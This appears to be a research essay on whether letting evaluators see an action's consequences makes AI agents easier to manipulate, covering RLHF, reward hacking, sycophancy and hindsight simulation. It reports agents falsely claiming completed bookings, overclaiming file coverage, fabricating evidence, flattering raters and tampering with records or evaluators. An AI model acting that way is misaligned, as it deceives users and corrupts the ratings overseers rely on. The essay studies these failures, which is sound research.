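# Does letting evaluators see downstream effects make them easier for agents to manipulate?

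## What an evaluator can be shown, and how an agent can influence the rating

An AI agent is a system, usually a large language model with access to software tools, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as searching the web, filling in forms, editing files and writing messages. Developers use ratings to train and test many agents. An evaluator (also called a rater or judge), who may be a person or another model, scores what the agent has done, and training then makes highly rated behaviour more common. Developers have to decide how much the evaluator sees before giving a score. A rating given before an action's consequences are known is a foresight rating, and it depends on the evaluator's prediction of them. If the evaluator has already seen consequences, real or simulated, the rating is a hindsight rating. Consequences can reveal that an agent's promise was empty, but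 the agent can also influence them, and researchers disagree about which of these facts should decide how much evaluators see.

### How ratings train an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions, in practice the weights of a neural network) to raise the expected total reward over a trajectory, the full sequence of states, actions and observations in one task. In a video game the reward can be the score, but nobody knows how to write down such a score for a helpful answer.

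*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the score with a person, who compared pairs of short clips and picked the better one. In the best-known demonstration, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. The choices took less than an hour of the person's time, while the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, most of which no person watched. A second learned function, the reward model, stood in for the person by predicting which clip the person would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward.

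This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which went on to become the central method for fine-tuning chat assistants. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps: developers collect feedback, fit a reward model to it, and optimise the policy against the reward model. For the fitting, a common assumption is that a person comparing outputs $A$ and $B$ prefers $A$ with probability

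$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

where $r$ is the worth the person attaches to each output. Two equally good outputs give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Fitting means finding the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. The last step then looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

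with $x$ the prompt and $y$ the reply. The second term penalises drift away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model that training started from. Without a penalty of this sort, Casper and colleagues note, language models often end up writing nonsense.

The agent usually trains against a reward model that imitates human raters, including their weaknesses. If confident wording led the original raters to give higher scores, the reward model will tend to score it higher too.

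Human raters are slow and expensive, and developers have other sources of reward. Besides learned reward models, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists rule-based checks, such as whether an answer matches the expected one or code runs, and model judges, which are language models that score or rank outputs directly. The simplest model judges base their verdict only on the text they are given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that also use tools to look for missing evidence before giving a verdict.

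### Reward hacking

All of these scores are proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true value of an output as $r^{\star}(x,y)$, the proxy as $\tilde{r}(x,y)$, and the gap between them as $\Delta = r^{\star} - \tilde{r}$. Early in training, the true value and the proxy tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the proxy can keep rising while the true value falls. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it.

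That definition doesn't require an intention to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" persona, which happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The habit of mentioning these creatures grew from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates its start to GPT-5.1.

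An older case from the 2017 work is more directly about what evaluators see. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The problem was the raters' view, and OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the picture so they could estimate depth. There are several quite different ways to improve evaluators' view of agents that book travel or manage files.

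### Four views of one hotel booking

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel room for under $150. The assistant replies that it has done so, and an evaluator has to rate its work.

An evaluator who sees only the agent's reply can judge whether it is clear and polite, but has to trust the agent about the rest. Users who click thumbs up at the end of a chat are usually in this position. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a nearly identical case with an assistant that books tickets. Their simulated users could not see when the booking tool returned an error, and tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned one. The model, a small Llama, behaved well at first. Within a few rounds of training on that feedback, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question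 whether the trip was a good idea.

The evaluator may instead see the real outcome. In the hotel example, this could be the hotel's own confirmation, which is available at once, or the guest's later experience, which takes weeks to arrive but reveals things no confirmation covers, such as the building site next door or the fee at check-in. Benchmarks for customer-service agents use outcomes that can be checked immediately. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades an agent by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. This can give a very different result from reading the agent's reply alone. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on the successor benchmark and classed 616 as "false success", meaning that the agent's last message reported a completed action, such as a refund, that had not happened.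 These made up a little under half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks. They made up 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, although one such domain is too few to be sure that the checking made the difference.

Third, the evaluator can be shown a simulated outcome. A model writes a plausible account of what happens next, in which the guest arrives at the desk and the clerk either finds the reservation or doesn't, and the evaluator reads it before rating the assistant. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed this hindsight simulation in *RLHS*, partly because exposing people to real bad outcomes is impractical and raises ethical problems.

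Finally, the evaluator may see the trajectory together with evidence the agent produced: tool calls, screenshots, and any report, log or explanation it has written about its own work. This view suits long tasks. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), model judges go through computer-use trajectories of up to hundreds of steps and decide which subgoal each step served and whether it made progress. A check of the final state cannot reveal this. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes SmartSnap, a system whose agents learn both to do the task and to choose screenshots as evidence for a lightweight judge to examine.

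It matters which parts of this material the surrounding software recorded and which the agent wrote or selected. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their final responses with automatic records of the files each model had opened. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file, and in 80.4% of those runs its final response claimed full coverage or did not mention that it had skipped files.

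Evidence and outcomes can also be hard to tell apart. In a flight-booking run from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the agent never verified the confirmation page, but it announced that the booking was complete and created two real calendar events with a reservation number and a "confirmed" status. An evaluator who opened the calendar would have found what looked like an outcome, but the events only repeated the agent's claim.

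### Routes of influence

A route of influence is any path from the agent's action to the rating. The idea comes from causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to the things it can affect. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use these diagrams to work out what an agent could gain by influencing. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. Such a path shows that influence is possible, but not that it will occur.

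For the hotel booking the main paths look like this:

| The evaluator sees | In the hotel case | Path from action to rating |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | "Your room is booked" | reply → evaluator's expectation → rating |
| The real outcome | The hotel's confirmation, or the guest's stay | booking → hotel's records or guest's stay → rating |
| A simulated outcome | A generated account of the guest's arrival | reply → guest's decision to travel → simulated arrival → rating |
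| The trajectory with agent-produced evidence | Tool log, screenshots, the assistant's report | tool calls → log → rating; report → evaluator's picture of the work → rating |

More than one row can apply at once. An evaluator who checks the hotel's confirmation has usually read the assistant's message too, so the assistant can still influence the rating by shaping expectations. That influence is weaker, because a missing reservation will outweigh a cheerful message, but the assistant can now also influence the rating through the evidence of the outcome. When a model simulates the outcome, the assistant's influence depends largely on what the model's prompt includes. Liang and colleagues point out that a developer can leave the conversation out of that prompt, so that the assistant's wording cannot directly affect the simulated facts.

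None of these paths is bad in itself. The assistant is supposed to earn its rating through the hotel's records, by making a reservation. The problem is that it may be able to get the same rating by tampering, which means changing the measurement, the record or the evaluator instead of the thing the evaluator wants to measure. Forging a confirmation would be tampering with the record. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of tampering with the evaluator, in which a personal assistant that trains on its user's satisfaction may gradually turn the user into someone who gives high ratings.

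An agent can also influence the rating by producing some of the evidence itself, a possibility that much of the theory omits. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse raters who see only part of what happened. They assume that what the raters see depends on the state of the world and never directly on the agent's actions. They acknowledge that this excludes the case of an AI that manages someone's assets and assures the owner that the assets are growing. The hotel assistant's report on its own work is another such case.

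### Three separate questions

When people ask whether evaluators should see more, they often have three different things in mind. One is accuracy, meaning how reliably the evaluator tells good work from bad. More material does not guarantee better accuracy. Advani gave five model judges from 2024 and 2025 the full trajectories of customer-service runs and had them separate false successes from real ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, no combination of judge and prompt got above 0.65, even with the task's full specification. The judges relied on confident closing language. A judge that rates an agent accurately may also do worse after the agent is trained on its ratings, because training changes the agent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people with a few minutes per item check a model's answers.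 After RLHF, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers had risen by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

Showing the evaluator downstream effects can make ratings more accurate while also giving the agent more ways to influence them. An evaluator who sees the hotel's confirmation will catch a false claim that they would have missed if they had seen only the agent's reply. But the rating then also depends on the confirmation record, which a sufficiently capable agent might alter.

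An open path does harm through training only if the resulting reward reinforces the actions that exploited it. If an inspector read every guest's complaint but never passed a score back to the learning algorithm, the assistant could still fool the inspector, but training would not teach it to. The timing of feedback also matters. Uesato and colleagues observe that an action cannot corrupt feedback that arrives before the agent carries out the action.

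If a model adopts a coding style that it believes its grader rewards, training may have made it pursue the rating itself, or it may have inferred that the user likes the style too. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI tests which preferences the model follows when the grader's supposed preferences conflict with those of the user or the developer. In the version of this test that Rogero summarises, OpenAI's model o3 strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and did so more as training went on.

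Two proposals from 2025 take opposite approaches to what evaluators should be shown. Liang and colleagues propose showing evaluators an action's real or simulated consequences before they rate it, so that the agent has less to gain from inflating their expectations. Farquhar and colleagues, who are concerned with future agents whose plans people cannot follow, propose keeping observed consequences out of the rating to reduce the agent's incentive to arrange them.

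## Rating before the outcome is known: influencing the evaluator's prediction

A user who clicks thumbs up on a hotel booking before travelling is predicting how the stay will go. The assistant can raise the user's expectations by booking a good room, but also by describing a mediocre one warmly or not mentioning the building site next door. The learning algorithm receives only the click, which is the same in each case.

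Formally, a foresight rating is an expected value over the outcomes the evaluator thinks likely, and the agent's words can change which outcomes those are. Hiding the real outcome from the evaluator stops the agent from influencing the rating through the hotel's records, but not through what it says. How much the agent can gain this way depends on whether people misjudge replies in a predictable direction. Researchers have studied this most in the case of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

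### Raters who prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often apologised for correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

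To find out whether raters had encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had picked the more helpful reply of each pair. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. The researchers then fitted a model of the raters' choices,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if reply $A$ shows more of feature $i$, $-1$ if $B$ does and $0$ if they are level, $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that RLHF uses to turn a difference in worth into a probability. The model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature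 moved the probability by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

In a harder test, crowd workers without internet access or fact-checking tools chose between two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. The workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues produced the agreeing replies by prompting a model to agree and keeping the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so the figure is closer to what very skilled flattery could achieve than to what happens in an ordinary chat.

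Those workers were judging a stranger's conversation, whereas in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either affirmed their conduct or did not. People who talked to the affirming assistant rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a second experiment, 804 people read about invented conflicts. The difference in ratings was again 9%, and willingness to repair the relationship was 28% lower. Both experiments measured intentions, and nobody followed up on what happened to the relationships. Participants rated the advice straight after receiving it, so its later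 effects on their relationships could not have influenced the ratings.

### How training amplifies a small bias

Training on such ratings may not always make a model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. But other forms decreased when they drew several replies from a model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest.

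Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when to expect which. The usual RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each reply's original probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the user has stated something false and the starting model agrees with it with probability $q$. Write $m_1$ for the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing replies and $m_0$ for the average over correcting ones. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

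$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}.$$

Agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction and $\beta = 1$, a model that agreed half the time will agree 73% of the time after training. A model that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2.7% of the time, so training raises agreement much less in a model that is already sure of its facts.

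With a heavy penalty, the condition depends on which kind of reply has the higher average reward. With a light penalty, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can determine whether it holds, even if the typical agreeing reply scores lower than the typical correction. Raters who are right on average can therefore still train an agent to flatter them, if the optimisation is strong enough to find the few flattering replies that work best on them.

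To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts that each contained a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the top-scoring reply from larger batches made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, which may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when users rate replies to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the misconception will mistake agreement for accuracy.

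*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) raises a serious objection to blaming raters for all this. It measured sycophancy after every training stage of three open models, on three benchmarks. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example replies, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

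I'd put less weight on this than the title invites.

The models are small, with three to eight billion parameters. Their developers used methods that learn from a fixed set of compared replies, not the repeated optimisation against a reward model that Shapira and colleagues analyse. Larger models that had been through preference training themselves wrote many of the example replies, so the small models may have picked up raters' bias from them, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. In all three model families, the preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

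Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. They found that base models, which have had no training as assistants, rarely drop an answer because a user objects, while every later checkpoint does. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models often give way. Some of this disagreement may arise because many of the base models' replies are incoherent, which makes these models hard to test. Ratings could still remove sycophancy, wherever in training it starts. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, but this did not happen.

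### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the clicks probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the clicks, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

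Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The trial and the new reward signal both relied heavily on what users thought of replies soon after reading them, so a model that had learned to please users at that moment would do well on both.

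By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and started the rollback on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier in the same week as the longer account, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would make the rating reflect more of the advice's consequences, but it would also reward a model for changing what satisfies its users.

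### Errors that become harder to spot

Developers can warn raters about flattery more easily than about mistakes the raters cannot see. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators only had to say whether an answer was correct, and they earned more when they were right.

In the reading task, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question and could read the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. No evaluator knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

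Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each using a different reward model. The "general" reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two models. The "task-specific" one was trained on people's judgements of arguments like those in the experiment. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

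| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Evaluators who grew less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column shows that the averages were not produced by a few gullible evaluators. This evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the result just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.049$). Evaluators did not put in less effort after RLHF. They still used the full three minutes on reading questions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more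 tests.

Before RLHF, when the model was wrong, it sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Evaluators had the passage but only three minutes to search it, so it didn't protect them much.

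The student programmers could test the programs as well as read them, but they were also misled. Incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test that a student wrote. After RLHF, incorrect programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, although the model had never seen those tests in training. The programs were also more tangled, which pushed the students to rely on testing instead of following the logic. The students did observe some consequences, but only on a few easy inputs, the kind that training had rewarded the model for getting right.

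Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, meaning the right answer to the reading question or a pass on the full set of tests. Those models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This is the study's most direct evidence that the flawed reward caused the damage. In the reading task, withholding outcomes left the model with no later outcome to arrange and no record to forge, but evaluators were still easier to fool after the model was trained on the flawed reward than before.

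The models had about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators had only three minutes. Later studies have given evaluators more time and better sources, but used AI systems that had not been trained against those evaluators.

### More time and better sources

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of participants offered an extra $15 for every correct answer.

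The participants' research helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But they ended with about 74% of questions correct, while GPT-4 alone got 75%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who confirmed one of GPT-4's claims became surer of its conclusion. Another ten people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and got 73% right, and two of them beat all 106 participants who had seen one. That group is too small to show that people do better without the AI's answer, but seeing it brought no obvious benefit.

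In an earlier experiment, 192 people could question a model but not look anything up. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions where the model was wrong, but not overall.

How evidence is presented to a rater also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had raters check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The raters could search online, and some also had help from a separate AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages were right 73.3% of the time. They did better than unassisted raters when the fact-checker's own verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did better still when it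 was right, but they also tended to follow it when it was wrong, which cancelled the gain.

Even the quotations stopped helping once the raters had more practice. By then, unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing raters the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. The fact-checker in these experiments had no stake in the sentences it checked. An agent that supplied quotations about its own work and was trained on the resulting ratings would be rewarded for choosing the quotations raters found most convincing.

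## Showing the outcome before asking for a rating

A rater who has to predict how a purchase will turn out needs facts about the product, and often the only source is the assistant being rated. Liang and colleagues propose collecting the rating after the user has acted on the advice and the rater has seen the result. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) because a model generates the outcome. Their paper makes the most developed case so far for letting evaluators see downstream effects. A first version came out in January 2025, and the final one appeared in the *Findings* of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

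### Foresight value and hindsight value

The argument starts from the observation that advice has no worth apart from what the user does with it and what happens then. Suppose the conversation ends at step $k$ and the user acts for $N$ more steps. The user's utility is

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the user's action, $r$ is how good the result is for the user, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Write $EU(s_k, z_k^H)$ for the average of $U$, given the state of the world when the conversation ends, $s_k$, and the user's state of mind at that moment, $z_k^H$. The state of mind has to be in there because it decides what the user goes on to do.

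Someone who rates on the spot doesn't know $s_k$ and has to average over what they believe, which gives the foresight value:

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b^H(\cdot \mid z_k^H)}\left[EU(s_k, z_k^H)\right].$$

The hindsight value is almost the same expression:

$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z_k^W)}\left[EU(s_k, z_k^H)\right].$$

The foresight and hindsight values differ only in where the facts come from. The foresight value takes them from $b^H$, the user's beliefs after a conversation in which the assistant did much of the talking. The hindsight value takes them from $P^W$, the distribution that a world model (a system that predicts what happens next, here a language model) assigns to the facts. The world model's internal state $z_k^W$ need not contain anything the assistant said. Both values keep the user's state of mind inside $EU$, so the assistant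 can still change what the user does. Under the hindsight value, though, it can't change what the evaluator thinks would follow from those actions.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that television A has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure the claim is true, buying A has a foresight value of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. After an honest answer the shopper buys nothing, which is worth 0, so training on foresight favours the lie. In hindsight the lie is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0, so training on hindsight favours the honest answer.

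### From a conversation to a training signal

Liang and colleagues built their main experiments around an imaginary online shop. A small model, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, plays the shop's chatbot, and a much larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer. The customer must have one feature, such as 8K resolution, and can choose among three products. Only the chatbot can see all the products' features. In some versions, the customer also can't see the prices, or wants the cheapest product that meets the requirement.

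First the two models talk. The customer model then reasons in writing about what it has heard and chooses to buy A, B, C or nothing. To make the decisions more reliable, the researchers read its choice from the probabilities it assigns to the four letters. The simulation then shows the customer model whether the product has the feature, and only after that does the model give its feedback.

For training, the customer gives this feedback by visiting two stores, each with its own chatbot, and picking the one with the more satisfactory service. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each chatbot model and set aside 1,000 of them for validation. In the control condition, the customer compares the stores right after the conversations, without learning how the purchase turned out.

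The researchers then used the comparisons to train the chatbot with either PPO or DPO. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the chatbot against a reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the fixed set of comparisons. The researchers also tried two amounts of hindsight. "Partial" hindsight gives the customer limited information about the outcome, as in real life, and "oracle" hindsight gives all of it.

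Although the paper calls the control condition RLHF, a model rather than people gave the training feedback in both conditions. To check how well the model stood in for people, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios from the training set. The majority preferred the same store as the model in all ten, and the model's actions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, a perfect match would not be very surprising even if the model and the majority disagreed in a fifth of all scenarios.

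### When errors in the simulation matter

Simulated outcomes can be wrong, which might teach the chatbot the wrong lessons. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot still gains nothing by trying to distort these outcomes, because the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

Suppose the simulator in the television example gets the resolution wrong 20% of the time, at random. Lying about television A then has an average value of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, which is still worse than the 0 for honesty. With an error rate of $e$, the average value of lying is $2e - 1$, so honesty is better as long as the simulator is right more than half the time. Random errors make the training signal weaker and noisier, so the developer needs more data, but training still favors honesty. A rater's misplaced confidence is different because the chatbot can increase it by choosing more persuasive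 words.

The argument is weaker when the errors follow a pattern. The chatbot can't change what the simulator predicts for a given purchase, but it can influence which purchase the customer makes. If the simulator wrongly treated every television above $1,400 as 8K, a chatbot could get good ratings by steering customers towards them. This could happen even if the chatbot had no information about the error, since training would reinforce whichever recommendations scored well.

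*LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, describes a similar problem with an agent trained against a language model that played the user. The agent earned higher rewards in a run where the simulated user's replies were nearly deterministic than in one where they were much more varied, but its real competence at the tasks got worse, apparently because it had learned phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies. The main remedy was to make the simulated user more varied. RLHS uses one model to play the customer in every training conversation, so it could have the same problem.

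The chatbot's words can also affect the rating in two other ways. First, the customer model still has the conversation as input when it gives feedback, so it might rate a charming chatbot highly despite a bad purchase. Second, in the PPO runs, the reward model scores a reply using only the prompt and the reply. It was trained on feedback from customers who knew the outcome, but it doesn't receive the outcome as input, so it has to predict from the text which replies customers would prefer in hindsight. A chatbot can exploit errors in those predictions, as with any other reward model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats learned simulators and reward models as one problem for this reason. It proposes alternating between fitting the model to all the data collected so far and training a policy to find the model's most exploitable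 error.

Hindsight still has an advantage, because a chatbot can exploit foresight just by saying that the product is good, but to exploit a simulator it has to find a class of purchases that the simulator overrates.

### How long the evaluator has to wait

Some consequences arrive late, and an evaluator can't wait for ever. The main theorem in the paper puts a limit on how much this matters. It considers a rater who sees $N$ steps of what happened after the conversation and then compares two histories, $o$ and $o'$, with the same kind of noisy choice that RLHF usually assumes. The probability of preferring $o$ lies in the range

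$$\sigma\Big(\beta\big(R(o) - R(o') \pm \varepsilon\big)\Big), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $R$ is the total discounted reward in a history, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\beta$ is how closely the rater's choices follow the difference in reward between the two histories. The error term $\varepsilon$ accounts for rewards after the rater stops watching. In each later step, the two histories' rewards can differ by at most $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$, the gap between the best and worst possible rewards, and the discounts $\gamma^{N+1} + \gamma^{N+2} + \dots$ sum to $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$.

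Let rewards run from −1 to 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $N = 50$. Then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{0.9^{51} \times 2}{0.1} \approx 0.093.$$

If one history is better by a full point and $\beta = 1$, an ideal rater would prefer it 73% of the time, and the theorem puts the real rater between 71% and 75%. If the rater watches only ten steps, $\varepsilon$ is about 6.3 and the range runs from under 1% to over 99%. The result is also sensitive to $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which suits decisions with lasting effects, the rater would have to watch more than 760 steps to bring $\varepsilon$ back down to 0.093.

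These are worst cases, and most bad purchases become apparent sooner. But the theorem covers only the error from cutting off the observed outcome early. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case where $N = 0$, and a rater in that position would ignore the future entirely. Real raters do predict the future, and a chatbot can mislead them about it. The theorem therefore adds little to the case against foresight, which rests on the two definitions of value and on the experiments.

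The theorem also depends on the rater observing outcomes accurately. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues explicitly assume that the person can accurately estimate all the rewards received so far, and that the AI's output affects how the environment changes only through what the person does. The second assumption fits a shopping chatbot that can only talk well, but not an agent that can edit the order history. If the agent can change what the rater observes, a longer wait before the rating won't help.

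### Results in the simulated shop

The researchers scored each conversation in two ways. Satisfaction is the simulated customer's rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. True utility is 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. For a suitable product it is at most 1, and falls below that when a customer who cares about price pays more than necessary. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

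| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| PPO, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO, oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The average in the first row is −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of customers bought something without the one feature they needed, yet customers were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when all three in the shop were 4K. After training with partial hindsight, it told the same customer that none had 8K, and the customer bought nothing.

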